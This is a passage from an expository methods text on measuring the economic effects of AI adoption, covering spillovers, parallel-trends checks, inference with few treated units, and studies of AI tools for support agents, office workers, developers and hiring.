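A study of competition has to compare separate markets instead of teams. A freelance platform could offer an AI tool to different shares of its translators in different language pairs, since Dutch translators rarely compete with Korean ones. The shares using AI would differ less than planned if translators who weren't offered the tool secretly used AI anyway, and translators who work in several languages would spread the effects from one group to another. The estimates would also be imprecise if the platform had only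 a few dozen language pairs, however many translators worked in each.

Even with random assignment, researchers need a good exposure mapping if spillovers cross group boundaries. In *A Design-Based Approach to Testing and Inference in (Quasi-)Experiments with Spillovers*, Park (2026) reanalyzed a large cash-transfer experiment in rural Kenya. The original researchers had measured exposure by transfers within 2 kilometers. If that mapping were correct, households with the same transfers within 2 kilometers should do equally well on average, whatever their more distant neighbors received. Park's test uses the known random assignment to check such predictions.

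The test rejected the 2-kilometer radius for every outcome, and the smallest radius it did not reject was often 4 to 6 kilometers or more. With the revised mapping, the transfer multiplier, or the local economic activity generated by each dollar, fell from 2.5 to 1.60, close to the 1.54 that a separate economic model had predicted. In a similar exercise for a public works program in India, the data broadly supported the original 20-kilometer radius for the main income outcomes. A mapping that fits one setting can therefore be badly wrong in a similar one.

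### Applying the methods to AI

Distance is a natural measure of exposure to a clinic, but much of the work that AI affects is sold online. A translator in Manila may lose a client to one in Montreal but be unaffected by a neighbor who translates a different language. Researchers therefore need data on shared customers or overlapping products, which are harder to obtain than data on location.

Suppose a researcher uses distance anyway in the four-state example, and half of the non-adopters labeled "unexposed" actually lose clients online. The average output of the "unexposed" non-adopters is then 99.5 instead of 102. The estimated spillover shrinks from −5 to 97 − 99.5 = −2.5, and the estimated total effect on exposed adopters grows from 5 to 107 − 99.5 = 7.5. The estimated effect of their own adoption is still 107 − 97 = 10, because that comparison does not use the mislabeled firms.

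Simulations also suggest that estimates of the own-adoption effect are less sensitive to a wrong mapping. In *A unified framework for estimating direct causal effect under spatial confounding* (2026), the true effect was 2, and estimates with incorrect mappings were off by at most 0.016 on average. Estimates of spillovers would be more sensitive, according to the paper. The wrong mappings in these simulations were highly correlated with the right ones, but a map of office locations would not be if firms compete online.

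Sävje (2021), in *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings*, argues that an exposure mapping can capture an interesting part of the spillovers without describing them completely. He proves that standard estimators can recover these partial effects if the mapping's errors meet certain conditions, which researchers generally cannot test.

Some newer methods avoid choosing a mapping. *Difference-in-Differences under Local Dependence on Networks* (Sato and Sugasawa, 2026) assumes parallel trends among units whose neighbors have the same pattern of treatment. *Efficient difference-in-differences estimation under partial interference with incremental propensity score policies* (2026) also keeps the full list of who else has adopted, but assumes that spillovers stay within known clusters. Neither method solves the problem for AI, because researchers still have to know the network of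 competitors or where the clusters begin and end.

When every firm is exposed, the unexposed column of the table is empty. Xu's method can still estimate the own-adoption effect, but the data don't show what would have happened without any exposure. Suppose that each 10 percentage points of adoption among a firm's rivals reduces its output by 1 point, and that exposure ranges from 20% to 60%. Comparing the most and least exposed firms shows a loss of 4 points, but the most exposed firms have actually lost 6. Estimating the other 2 points requires an assumption about what happens below 20%, such as that losses are proportional to exposure.

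Early adopters tend to cluster in certain industries. Agyekum (2026), in *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?*, cites Statistics Canada figures showing that about four in ten Canadian firms in finance and insurance, and in information and cultural industries, reported using AI in 2026, compared with only a small minority in accommodation and food services. So non-adopters with many adopting rivals are often insurers, while those with few are often restaurants. A difference between their outcomes may reflect interest rates or tourism instead of AI. Comparing firms within the same industry is safer, but leaves less variation in how many of their rivals have adopted AI.

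Measuring a firm's exposure also requires records of AI use at firms outside the sample. A survey that reaches one firm in ten can show whether that firm uses AI, but not whether its main rivals do. Hidden use then causes errors in both a firm's own recorded status and its measured exposure. Surveying different firms each time is less of a problem, because *Doubly robust estimation of direct and spillover effects using multiple pre-treatment periods* (2026) presents a method that does not need to follow the same units over time.

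### A test for business stealing

Agyekum proposes a test that does not require knowing which rivals adopted. It uses the study's measure of how exposed each firm's own work is to generative AI, based on 2019–2021 payroll data. This differs from exposure to other firms' adoption, but it predicts which firms are likely to adopt. Because the payroll data predate ChatGPT, the measure can't reflect firms' later decisions about AI.

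The test measures how outcomes at the two-fifths of firms whose own work is least exposed to AI vary with the average exposure of their rivals' work, where rivals are all other firms in the same industry and province. If the low-exposure firms do worse where their rivals' work is more exposed, AI may be helping those rivals take their business. If they do better, that would suggest they gain more from their rivals' know-how or cheaper services than they lose to competition.

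So far, Agyekum has run the test only on synthetic data, with 20,000 artificial firms and no business stealing built in. The test correctly found no clear effect, with a coefficient of −0.0071 and a standard error of 0.0090. This result is not evidence about real Canadian firms, which Agyekum still plans to analyze. Showing that the test can detect business stealing would require a simulation that includes some.

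Real data will raise further difficulties. The 20,000 artificial firms belong to at most 400 local markets (40 industries in 10 provinces), and firms in the same market have nearly the same rivals, so the test has far fewer independent comparisons than firms. The test also leaves out rivals in other provinces or abroad, so a coefficient near zero could mean that AI is not moving business between firms or that it is moving business across provincial borders.

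## Checking whether a result holds up

Agyekum's test looks for one problem, firms with AI taking business from firms without it. Readers can apply more general checks to any rollout study, starting with what adopters were doing before they had AI.

### Trends before adoption

The usual risk in studies of AI is that adopters were already growing faster than other firms. A firm that is winning clients has money for AI software and a reason to buy it, because it has more work than its staff can handle. It would probably have kept outgrowing its competitors even if the software were useless.

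Researchers usually check for parallel trends in the event-study graph, and many accept them if no estimate before adoption differs significantly from zero. Roth (2022), in *Pretest with Caution*, warns that these tests may have low power, meaning that they often miss trends large enough to matter. Suppose that an AI tool has no effect, but the outcome rises 1 point more each quarter at adopters than at other firms, and each estimate has a standard error of 1 point. With only one quarter of data before the baseline, the estimate for that quarter averages −1, and a test at the 5% level misses the trend 83% of the time. Four quarters after the baseline, the gap has grown to 4 points, and the study will wrongly find a statistically significant effect 98% of the time.

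To see how much this matters in practice, Roth found 70 papers with event-study graphs in three leading economics journals and analyzed the 12 that met his criteria and had usable data. For each one, he calculated how steep a steady difference in trends would have to be for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The bias from such a trend was often about as large as the paper's reported effect. In the worst case, even a trend that the test would detect half the time produced a bias larger than the reported effect, and a 95% confidence interval would have contained the true effect only 24% of the time. None of the 12 papers discussed how large a trend its data could rule out.

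Keeping only the studies that pass the test can make the bias worse. Suppose adopters' true lead over other firms is 0 points two quarters before adoption, 2 points in the last quarter before it and 4 points in the first quarter after. With the last quarter before adoption as the baseline, the estimates should be −2 and +2. If chance lowers the measured lead in the baseline quarter from 2 to 1, they become −1 and +3. The graph now looks flatter before adoption, so the study is more likely to pass, but the false effect has grown from 2 points to 3.

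A longer record before adoption makes a difference in trends easier to detect. With four quarters before the baseline instead of one, the earliest estimate in the first example averages −4, and the test would almost always detect the trend. A post on the World Bank's Development Impact blog adds that a long record gives a difference in trends more time to emerge. But a long record is of little help if firms buy AI just after winning a big contract, because their growth would have been normal until then.

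Some econometricians still see a role for the test. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025), in *In Defense of the Pre-Test*, propose that researchers decide in advance how large a departure from parallel trends they will accept. If the departures before treatment exceed that limit, the researchers report no estimate. If not, they assume that later departures are no worse than earlier ones and widen the confidence interval to allow for them. Mikhaeil and Harshaw applied this method to a Vietnamese reform that abolished district councils in some provinces. Two of three outcomes passed, and the widened intervals for both included zero. The third, the presence of an agricultural center, failed, so they gave no estimate for it.

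### How large a departure would overturn the result

Parallel trends rarely holds exactly, so it is more useful to know how badly it would have to fail to overturn the result. Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, answer this by limiting how different the departures after adoption can be from those before it. Write dₜ for the gap that would have opened between adopters and comparison units by quarter t without AI. One version of their method assumes that after adoption

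|dₜ₊₁ − dₜ| ≤ M × (largest quarterly change in d before adoption).

The researcher chooses M. Setting it to 1 assumes that departures in each quarter after adoption are no larger than the largest one before adoption. Rambachan and Roth suggest this value as a natural benchmark when a study has about as many periods before adoption as after.

Suppose the estimated effect after four quarters is 5%, and the largest earlier departure was 1 point a quarter. Let M be the largest later departure allowed, as a multiple of that earlier one. If M is 1, the gap could have changed by up to 4 points in either direction over four quarters without AI, so the effect lies between 5 − 4 = 1% and 5 + 4 = 9%. In general, the range is 5 ± 4M. The result fails once M reaches 1.25, because the range then includes zero.

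The range widens with every quarter after adoption. If the estimated effect stays at 2%, the range would be 1% to 3% after one quarter and 0% to 4% after two. This makes the long-run effects of AI the hardest to establish.

Another version of the method suits trends that change slowly, such as a firm's steady growth. It assumes that the trend continues but lets its slope change a little each quarter. If adopters had been gaining 1 point a quarter before they got AI, that trend would account for 4 of the 5 points, leaving an effect of 1%. Letting the slope change by up to 0.1 points a quarter widens the estimate to a range of 0% to 2%. The 5% estimate is therefore much weaker if the main worry is steady growth than if it is occasional shocks in either direction.

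These ranges leave out sampling error, which would widen them. If the 5% estimate has a standard error of 1 point, allowing for both sampling error and departures with M at 1 pushes the lower end below zero. The largest earlier departure is also an estimate, and if the data before adoption are noisy, the true departures may have been larger.

Liu (2025) describes another difficulty with staggered adoption in *Cohort-Anchored Robust Inference for Event-Study with Staggered Adoption*. Suppose the data cover 2023 to 2025 and firms adopt AI at the start of either 2024 or 2025. Only the 2025 adopters have data from more than a year before adoption, and only the 2024 adopters have data from more than a year after it. The standard calculation may therefore use one cohort's departures from parallel trends before adoption to limit the other's departures after adoption. Liu instead limits each cohort's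 departures using its own past and a fixed comparison group. When he reanalyzed the effect of minimum wages on teenage employment, allowing for nearly steady trends, the standard method's range of possible effects was centered on zero, while his stayed centered well below zero. His method needs cohorts large enough to give reasonably precise estimates.

All these bounds assume that past departures indicate how large later ones could be. A shock larger than any in the record, such as a sudden rise in interest rates that hurts adopters less than other firms, can still overturn the result. The record also does not show how large spillovers from AI might be, because they could not occur before anyone had AI.

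### When only a few units adopt

The standard error itself may be wrong if AI reaches only one country or a handful of languages first. Italy's ban on ChatGPT, for example, affected one country, however many Italian programmers are in the data. Those programmers share the same economy, holidays and laws, so their outcomes move together. Suppose that national shocks to output have a standard deviation of 3 points and differences between individual programmers have one of 30. The average output of N programmers in the country then has a standard deviation of

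√(3² + 30²/N).

The standard error is 4.2 points with 100 programmers and 3.0 with 10,000. Adding more programmers cannot reduce it below 3, because averaging does not remove a shock that they all share. A researcher who treats the 10,000 programmers as independent would calculate a standard error of only 0.3 points.

Treating each country as one observation does not solve the problem if only one country is treated. Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich (*Inference with few treated units*, 2025) simulated data with 100 comparison units and no true effect. A conventional test at the 5% level should find a false effect 5% of the time, but it did so 84% of the time with one treated unit and 15% with five. With one treated unit, the regression fits that unit's outcome exactly, so the standard error includes none of its random variation. Researchers often "cluster" standard errors by country to allow for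 shared shocks, but *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), a guide to the method, warns that these standard errors can easily be too small by a factor of five or more with one treated cluster. They are just as unreliable with very few comparison clusters.

Placebo reassignment is more reliable. The researcher pretends that each comparison country in turn was the treated one, calculates its "effect", and checks how unusual the real estimate is. If the real estimate is −3.2% and 4 of 20 comparison countries have placebo effects at least as large in either direction, the p-value is (4 + 1)/21, or 24%, so an estimate that size could easily be chance. With 20 comparison countries, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 4.8%, so a study with one treated country needs about 20 others to reach the usual 5% threshold.

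More reassignments are possible when several units are treated. If an AI feature reaches 3 of 13 languages first, there are 286 ways to choose those three, so the p-value can be much smaller. But the test assumes that, without AI, the treated units would have varied as much as the others. Alvarez and colleagues note that small states usually have more variable averages than large ones, so the test finds false effects too often when the treated state is small. Researchers can adjust for size, but not for differences in variability that they can't estimate from the data. They can instead compare the change after treatment with the treated unit's earlier changes, which requires a long record and stable conditions.

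A synthetic comparison group, or synthetic control, helps when no single country resembles the treated one. The researcher chooses a weighted average of untreated countries that matches the treated country's past, for instance 50% of country A, 30% of B and 20% of C. If their output indexes later stand at 102, 104 and 100, the prediction for the treated country is

0.5 × 102 + 0.3 × 104 + 0.2 × 100 = 102.2.

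If the treated country's actual output is 99, the estimated effect is −3.2 points. A close match in the past makes the comparison more believable, but with only one treated country, the researcher still needs placebo tests or something similar to judge whether −3.2 is unusual.

### Signs of spillovers

An event-study graph shows only the difference between adopters and comparison units, so it helps to see each group graphed separately too. If the comparison group's output was rising steadily and starts to fall when other firms adopt AI, the adopters may be taking its clients. In a staggered rollout, a new downward bend after each wave of adoption is stronger evidence of this than a single bend, which could come from a recession. A smooth trend in the comparison group is only mildly reassuring, because an economic upswing can hide losses to adopters.

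Another check is to estimate the effect twice, once with comparison firms that compete closely with adopters and once with firms that do not. Suppose the estimate is 9 points with close competitors and 5 with distant firms. If both groups would have followed the same trend without AI, adoption lowered the close competitors' output by 4 points relative to the distant firms' output. If the distant firms were also unaffected by adoption, the close competitors lost 4 points and the total effect on adopters is 5. But the distant firms may have been on a different trend, so the reader should check whether the two comparison groups moved together before the rollout.

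An effect that reaches every firm equally can pass all these tests. The table shows two cases with the same data, in output points.

| | No spillovers | Spillover on every firm |
|---|---|---|
| Change that would have occurred without AI | 0 | +3 |
| Spillover on every firm | 0 | −3 |
| Own-adoption effect | 5 | 5 |
| Observed change at adopters | 5 | 5 |
| Observed change at close and distant comparison firms | 0 | 0 |
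| Total effect of AI on adopters | 5 | 2 |

In both cases, the comparison group's path is flat and the estimate is 5 whichever comparison firms the researcher uses. Trends before adoption can also be perfectly parallel, because the spillover starts only with the rollout. The spillover is another example of the missing intercept, a shift that all firms share.

### How 49 published studies fared

*Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends* (Chiu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) examines how often published results in political science survive checks on parallel trends. It covers 102 articles published in three leading journals between 2017 and 2023, all of which used observational data on the same units over time and a treatment that was either present or absent. Of these, 64 used a two-way fixed effects regression, and the researchers reproduced the main result of 49. They re-estimated all 49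 with the imputation method, then applied a modified version of Rambachan and Roth's bounds to the 42 studies with enough periods before treatment. In the table, a result holds if it was statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Check | Studies | Results that held |
|---|---|---|
| Original regression | 49 | 48 |
| Imputation | 49 | 37 |
| Imputation, M = 0 | 42 | 21 |
| Imputation, M = 0.5 | 42 | 8 |

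In this version, setting M at 0 means that any departure from parallel trends in the last period before treatment continues unchanged afterwards, not that parallel trends holds. Setting M at 0.5 lets the departure change in each later period by up to half the largest earlier change.

Changing the estimator weakened the results less than relaxing the parallel trends assumption did. The imputation estimate always had the same sign as the original. Some results lost statistical significance because the estimate shrank, and others because the standard error grew, by 25% on average. In at least six of the 49 studies, trends before treatment made the assumption highly implausible.

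Most of the other failures came from low power, meaning the data were too imprecise to distinguish the estimated effect from a modest departure from parallel trends. Chiu and colleagues stress that these failures do not make the original findings wrong. One result, that Asian American candidates attract a larger share of their donations from Asian American donors, held until the assumed departure from parallel trends reached 2.5 times the largest one seen before treatment.

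Passing the stricter test takes much more data. In the earlier example with an effect of 5%, setting M at 0.5 allows for a 2-point departure from parallel trends after four quarters, which leaves 3 points to distinguish from zero. The standard error then has to be about three fifths of what would be sufficient under exact parallel trends, which requires nearly three times as many firms.

The reanalysis did not address spillovers between units, so even the eight results that held could be wrong if the treatment also affected the comparison group. Chiu and colleagues note that researchers rarely question or test the assumption that there are no spillovers.

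## Rollouts to workers inside a company

A rollout inside one company avoids some of the problems that weaken comparisons between firms or countries. The company knows who got access to a tool and when, and employees with and without it do the same job in the same economy. But coworkers share customers, managers and know-how, so it is harder to defend the assumption that one worker's access doesn't affect another's results.

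### AI for customer support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied 5,172 support agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American software company. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, and a typical chat lasted about 40 minutes. The AI tool, built on one of OpenAI's GPT models, suggested replies and linked to relevant company documents. Its developer had trained it on past chats, marking which ones came from top agents. Agents could ignore the suggestions and followed 38% of them on average.

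The company introduced the tool mainly in autumn 2020 and the following winter. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online training session, and only two people ran the sessions. The company had also bought a limited number of licenses. In the end 1,636 agents received access, and about 3,500 never did.

The main outcome is the number of customer problems an agent resolved per hour. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that access raised it by 0.30, or 15% of the treated agents' earlier average of 1.97. Most of the gain came from speed. Chats became 3.7 minutes shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved rose by a statistically insignificant 1.3 percentage points, and customer satisfaction barely changed.

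Lower-performing and newer agents gained the most. The researchers ranked agents by their speed, resolution rate and customer satisfaction before the agents received the tool. The lowest fifth gained 0.53 resolutions per hour, or 36%, while the highest fifth gained 0.02, with a standard error of 0.07. Agents in their first month on the job gained 0.71, and those with more than a year of experience gained 0.03. The best agents resolved a slightly smaller share of problems than before. Some agents may have landed in the lowest fifth after a few unlucky months and then recovered without help from AI. But if such rebounds explained the whole pattern, the top agents' output per hour should have fallen, and it stayed about the same.

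The researchers used software outages to test whether agents had learned from the tool or only relied on it. While the tool was working, chats were 3 to 5 minutes shorter than before adoption. During outages soon after adoption, the change in chat length was too noisy to distinguish from zero. During later outages, chats were 2 to 9 minutes shorter than before adoption, and the reduction was mainly among agents who had followed the suggestions closely.

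The evidence from outages is weaker than the main result. Learning from the tool should not make agents faster without it than with it, so the chats during outages probably differed in other ways. Some agents also kept receiving suggestions during an outage. In this comparison, chats had already become 1 to 2 minutes shorter in the months before agents got the tool.

### How sound the comparison is

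Managers chose who attended training and when. According to employees of the AI company, managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions to avoid long waits for customers. This explains why teammates started at different times, but not how managers chose who went first. Agents who later received the tool were already resolving 2.0 problems per hour, compared with 1.7 for agents who never received it. DiD removes this kind of fixed gap, and adding a constant for each agent lowers the estimate from 0.47 to 0.37.

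A bigger concern is that managers may have favored agents who were already improving. New agents improve quickly even without AI, from about 1.8 resolutions per hour to 2.5 within eight to ten months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjust for months of experience, which lowers the estimate further, to 0.30. Managers could still have picked the faster learners among equally experienced agents, but those agents would have pulled ahead gradually. Instead, output jumped in the first month with AI, rose slightly in the second and then held steady.

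The researchers also estimated the effect in several other ways.

| Method | Extra resolutions per hour | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional regression | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Sun and Abraham | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Imputation | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| Team's start date as an instrument | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Pilot with 22 treated agents | 0.20 | 0.09 |

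All the estimates are positive, but they range from 10% to 29% of the earlier average. Three of the four newer estimators give much larger effects than the traditional regression, so comparisons with already-treated workers may have made the headline figure too small. The exception is de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille's method, which in its original form counts only the immediate effect.

The instrumented estimate is meant to deal with managers' choices. The researchers predicted when each agent would get access from the date when the first member of the agent's team did, and based the estimate on predicted instead of actual access. A manager's opinion of one agent should have little influence on when the whole team starts. But this method assumes that the team's start affects an agent's output only through the agent's own access, and spillovers between teammates would violate that. A team's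 start raised a member's probability of having access by 31 percentage points, so the method divides the change in output by 0.31. If working alongside AI users added 0.05 resolutions per hour, the estimate would be too high by 0.05/0.31, or about 0.16 resolutions per hour.

In an August 2020 pilot, the company gave the tool to a random half of about 50 agents. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could identify 22 of the agents who received it but could not identify the randomized control group, so they compared the 22 with all agents who did not yet have the tool. The 95% confidence interval for this comparison runs from 0.04 to 0.37.

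Subcontractors did not record resolutions for every agent, so the main estimate uses only 12,295 of the 21,839 monthly observations. Chats handled per hour, which were recorded for all agents, also rose by about 15%. The rollout's early date also strengthens the comparison, because ChatGPT did not come out until November 2022 and agents in the comparison group had little opportunity to use AI secretly.

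### Spillovers between support agents

In October 2020, on average, 5% of a team's active members had the AI tool. By January 2021 about 70% did, so an agent who was still waiting usually had several teammates with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues write that agents work individually and that the quality of one agent's work does not directly affect the others. But agents could still affect one another through the supply of chats and their managers.

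The company sent each new chat to an agent who was free. Suppose 20 agents handle 40 chats an hour, two each. Ten of them get AI, finish faster and take 22 chats, which leaves 18 for the others. The AI users now average 2.2 chats each and the others 1.8, so the difference-in-differences estimate is 0.4. That is twice the AI users' gain, even though the group handles no more chats than before. If customers are always waiting in a queue, however, faster agents don't reduce the number of chats the others handle.

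The paper has no figures on queues or idle agents, but the 8.5% fall in chat time is unlikely to come from competition for chats, because an AI user who takes the next chat does not make a colleague's current chat any longer. Shorter chats alone would let an agent handle about 9% more chats per hour. The rest of the 15% increase came from handling more chats at once, which is more likely to have involved taking chats that colleagues would otherwise have handled.

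Coaching could push the estimate the other way. Managers met each agent once a week to give feedback. If AI users needed less help, managers would have had more time for agents without AI, which would raise the comparison group's output and make the estimate too small. This is plausible, because customers' requests to speak to a manager fell by almost a quarter among agents with AI. Managers could also pass on good answers from AI users' chats, and colleagues could copy them. But if managers spent more time helping people use the new tool, agents without it would get less coaching and the estimate would be too large.

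Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not test directly for spillovers, but two of their results suggest that little know-how reached agents without AI. One is the similarity between the chats of the weakest and strongest agents, which stayed at about 0.55 among those without AI and rose to 0.61 among those with it, on a scale where 1 means identical meaning. If agents still waiting for AI had been copying its suggestions, their chats should have become more alike too. However, the solution to a tax problem can spread through a team without much change in how people write.

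Agents who got the tool early, midway or late in the rollout had similar gains in their first month with it. If the late group had already learned a lot from colleagues, it should have had less to gain. But the late group also started with a more recently updated model, which could have hidden any difference.

A direct test would compare agents still waiting for AI in teams with many AI users to those in teams with few. Only 81 of the 133 teams have AI users, so the other 52 could serve as an unexposed group. This comparison would measure the effects of coaching and copying, but it would miss competition for chats if the company sent them to any free agent regardless of team.

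### Microsoft 365 Copilot in 66 firms

Randomizing access removes the doubt about managers' choices, and giving it to only a few people limits spillovers. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did both, with 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms. Each firm gave a random half of its participants Microsoft 365 Copilot, which adds AI to email, documents and video meetings, and kept the groups separate for up to six months. Firms started at different dates, but the researchers compared workers only with others at the same firm, so they never used workers who already had Copilot as the comparison group for those just getting it.

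Firms could buy only 300 licenses each. The median participant had one close coworker with Copilot, or 12% of the people they worked with most, so spillovers were probably much weaker than among the support agents.

Workers with access spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, down from an average of 11.7 hours. Time in meetings did not change significantly, although workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. Dillon and colleagues suggest that workers can change their email habits by themselves but need their coworkers' agreement to shorten meetings.

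The researchers then split the sample by the share of close coworkers who had Copilot. Access saved 1.4 hours of email in the half with more such coworkers and 1.2 hours in the other half, a difference that is not statistically significant. A worker's own access therefore had a similar effect in both settings, but spillovers could still have helped treated and comparison workers equally. Measuring those spillovers would require comparing workers without Copilot who had many coworkers with it to those who had few, and firms did not assign those shares at random.

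Some comparison workers obtained Copilot licenses anyway, and anyone could use ChatGPT. The 1.3 hours is the effect of being assigned a license, regardless of which tools people then used. Dillon and colleagues also estimate the effect of regular use, meaning use in at least half the weeks, at 3.6 hours. This is 1.3 divided by 0.36, because assignment raised the share of regular users by about 36 percentage points.

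The 3.6-hour estimate is too high if occasional use also saves time. Over 90% of the treated group tried Copilot at least once, so an estimate for any use would be close to 1.3 hours. Neither figure accounts for ChatGPT use, because the data cover only activity in Microsoft's products.

The trial also measured time instead of output. The researchers could not see what anyone wrote, so they cannot say whether people used the hours they saved to do better or more valuable work. Dillon and colleagues disclose that three of the four authors worked for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, and that they had full discretion over the results.

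### Coding assistants at three companies

In the trials that Cui and colleagues analyzed, the comparison groups received the tool after a few months. Microsoft's trial had 1,746 developers and ran from September 2022 to April 2023. Accenture's had 320 and ran from July to December 2023. The unnamed company invited 432 teams over six weeks, with about a sixth of the teams joining each week.

Developers in Microsoft's trial were slow to start using GitHub Copilot. After two weeks, only 8.5% of the treated group had signed up, and the share reached 42.5% only after two reminders in February 2023. Microsoft opened access to everyone soon afterwards. By January 2024, 75.6% of the treated group and 64.0% of the comparison group had adopted it.

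To deal with this, Cui and colleagues kept the later months in the data but weighted each period by the gap in adoption between the groups. They then used random assignment to estimate the effect of adopting Copilot. The table compares that estimate with two others from their online appendix. All are percentage changes in completed pull requests, which are proposed code changes, with standard errors in parentheses.

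| Company | DiD, using developers' actual start dates | Random assignment, before the comparison group had access | Random assignment, all months, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 7.6 (2.5) | 22.2 (22.0) | 27.4 (12.9) |
| Accenture | 52.7 (9.5) | 18.7 (19.0) | 17.9 (18.7) |
| Unnamed company | 1.7 (2.5) | n/a | 54.0 (42.6) |
| Combined | 6.2 (1.7) | 20.2 (14.4) | 26.1 (10.3) |

In the months before the comparison groups had access, the combined effect is not statistically significant, so the headline 26% depends on the weighting and on the later months. Estimates from those later months can be too high if people get better at using Copilot. For example, if treated users gained 12% from it in January 2024 and comparison users, who had started later, gained 10%, the gap in output would be 0.756 × 12 − 0.640 × 10 = 2.7 points. Dividing by the 11.6-point gap in adoption gives an effect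 of 23%, about twice the true one. The weighting limits this problem because months with a small adoption gap count for less.

The DiD column shows what an ordinary rollout study of the same developers would have found. Its combined estimate of 6.2% looks much more precise than the estimate from random assignment, but it depends on when developers chose to start. The confidence interval from random assignment runs from 6% to 46%, so the trials cannot show that the DiD estimate is wrong. The DiD results also depend on how researchers measure change. At Accenture, a model of proportional changes gives 22.5% instead of 52.7%.

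The trials also handled spillovers between coworkers differently. Accenture randomized individuals, so a developer with Copilot could help a teammate in the comparison group. The unnamed company randomized whole teams, so help between teammates is part of the estimated effect, and only help across teams can contaminate the comparison group. Microsoft randomized 1,130 developers by team and 616 individually. The standard error for its whole trial was 13 points, so a comparison of the two parts would be far too noisy to reveal spillovers.

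The combined estimate leaves out an earlier trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Among the remaining 204 developers, completed pull requests fell by 39%, but the standard error was 37 points and the records of who used Copilot were incomplete. Cui and colleagues registered the study in October 2024, after all the trials had ended.

### From output to hiring and pay

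The customer support study gives good evidence that, at that company, access to an assistant built on an early GPT model raised an agent's output when colleagues' access did not change. The size of the gain is less certain than the headline 15% suggests, and new and less skilled agents gained the most. Some of an agent's gain may have come from colleagues' chats, so the estimate does not show how much the agents' total output rose.

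Even a precise estimate of the productivity gain for the whole company would not show how AI affected jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the company could resolve the same number of problems with 12% fewer hours of work. But if faster and better support leads more customers to ask for help, the company might need more agents. A 15% productivity gain is compatible with either outcome. Comparing coworkers with and without AI cannot show which one occurred, because a hiring freeze would affect the whole company.

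The researchers say they did not design the study to measure effects on employment or wages, and their data do not include pay, the company's overall demand for labor or the skills of new hires. Agents with AI were less likely to leave, which could reduce hiring, but the company may have given licenses to people it expected to stay. Managers believed bonuses had risen because agents were meeting their targets more often. They also said companies often raise targets when too many agents meet them, so higher output may not raise pay for long.

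## Adoption by firms, and its effects on jobs and productivity

To find out how AI affects hiring, economists compare firms that have adopted it with firms that have not. Two large American studies of this kind have conflicting results on junior jobs.

### Two studies with opposite results

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) links online résumés to job advertisements at nearly 285,000 firms. It identifies adopters by their advertisements for "integrators", people whose job is to build generative AI into a firm's work. Of almost 200 million advertisements, about 603,000 contained a term such as "ChatGPT" or "prompt engineering", and a language model classified 131,845 of those as advertisements for integrators. A firm counts as an adopter if it posted at least one integrator job by March 2025. The 10,599 adopters are 3.7% of the firms but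 account for 17.3% of the employment.

Junior employment at adopters fell by 7.7% relative to other firms in the six quarters from the beginning of 2023. Senior employment kept growing faster at adopters, as it had since 2015. Hosseini and Lichtinger's main specification compares junior with senior staff inside each firm, which removes any shock that affects both equally, and gives a fall of about 10%. These estimates compare all eventual adopters with other firms by calendar date, regardless of when each adopter first advertised. When they date each firm by its first advertisement and use Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, junior employment is 8% lower after two years.

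*A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) found growth instead. The study linked payments made through Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, to workforce records for 21,559 firms. Adoption starts with the first of three consecutive months in which a firm pays AI vendors at least $100. "High-intensity" adopters are the top third by AI spending per employee in those three months. They averaged $34 per employee a month, compared with $3 for the rest. The study compared adopters with firms in the same spending group that adopted later.

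| | Hosseini and Lichtinger | Kharazian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 10,599 | 1,664 high-intensity, 3,969 low-intensity |
| Average staff of adopters | 543 | 27 high-intensity, 193 low-intensity |
| Start of adoption | First advertisement for an integrator | First month of sustained AI spending |
| Comparison firms | Mostly firms that never adopt | Later adopters with similar spending |
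| Junior employment | −8% after two years | +12% high-intensity, −2% low-intensity (average over two years) |
| Junior employment before adoption | Already falling | 2 of 11 monthly estimates differ from zero (high-intensity), none (low-intensity) |

Total headcount also rose at high-intensity adopters, by 10.2%, but 3 of the 11 estimates before adoption differ significantly from zero, when about one in 20 would by chance. Two of the researchers work for Ramp and the third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the workforce records. They end their paper by advising young people to choose employers that use AI, which makes sense only if AI caused the growth.

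Both studies take their employment data from Revelio's database of online professional profiles, and both define junior staff as its two lowest seniority levels. The estimates in the table also use the same method, so neither the workforce data nor the method can explain the disagreement.

### Why the results differ

High-intensity adopters in the Ramp data are smaller on average than other adopters. They make up 30% of adopting firms but employ only about 5% of those firms' workers. High-intensity adopters had a gain of 10.2% and the other adopters a loss of 0.6%, so the overall effect is about zero when the two groups are weighted by employment.

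The two studies nearly agree when the comparison is limited to Ramp's low-intensity adopters, which are closer in size to the firms that advertise for integrators. The estimated change in entry-level jobs at these adopters is −1.7%, with a confidence interval from about −5% to +2%, and the entry-level share of staff fell by half a percentage point. An 8% decline that takes two years to develop would average about 3% over the period, which is inside that interval. The studies therefore conflict mainly over small firms that spend heavily on AI.

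Those firms may have been about to grow anyway. Eighteen months after adoption, the estimated gain in headcount is 32%. A firm with 27 employees would have added eight or nine people, who would cost over $1 million a year at these firms' average salary, while its initial AI spending would have been about $900 a month. An effect of AI that large is conceivable, but a new round of investment would more easily explain both the hiring and the AI subscriptions. Venture capital funds back 34% of the AI adopters in the data and 9.5% of the firms that never adopted. Later adopters are a better comparison group than never-adopters, but they don't solve this problem if firms buy AI in the same month they raise money.

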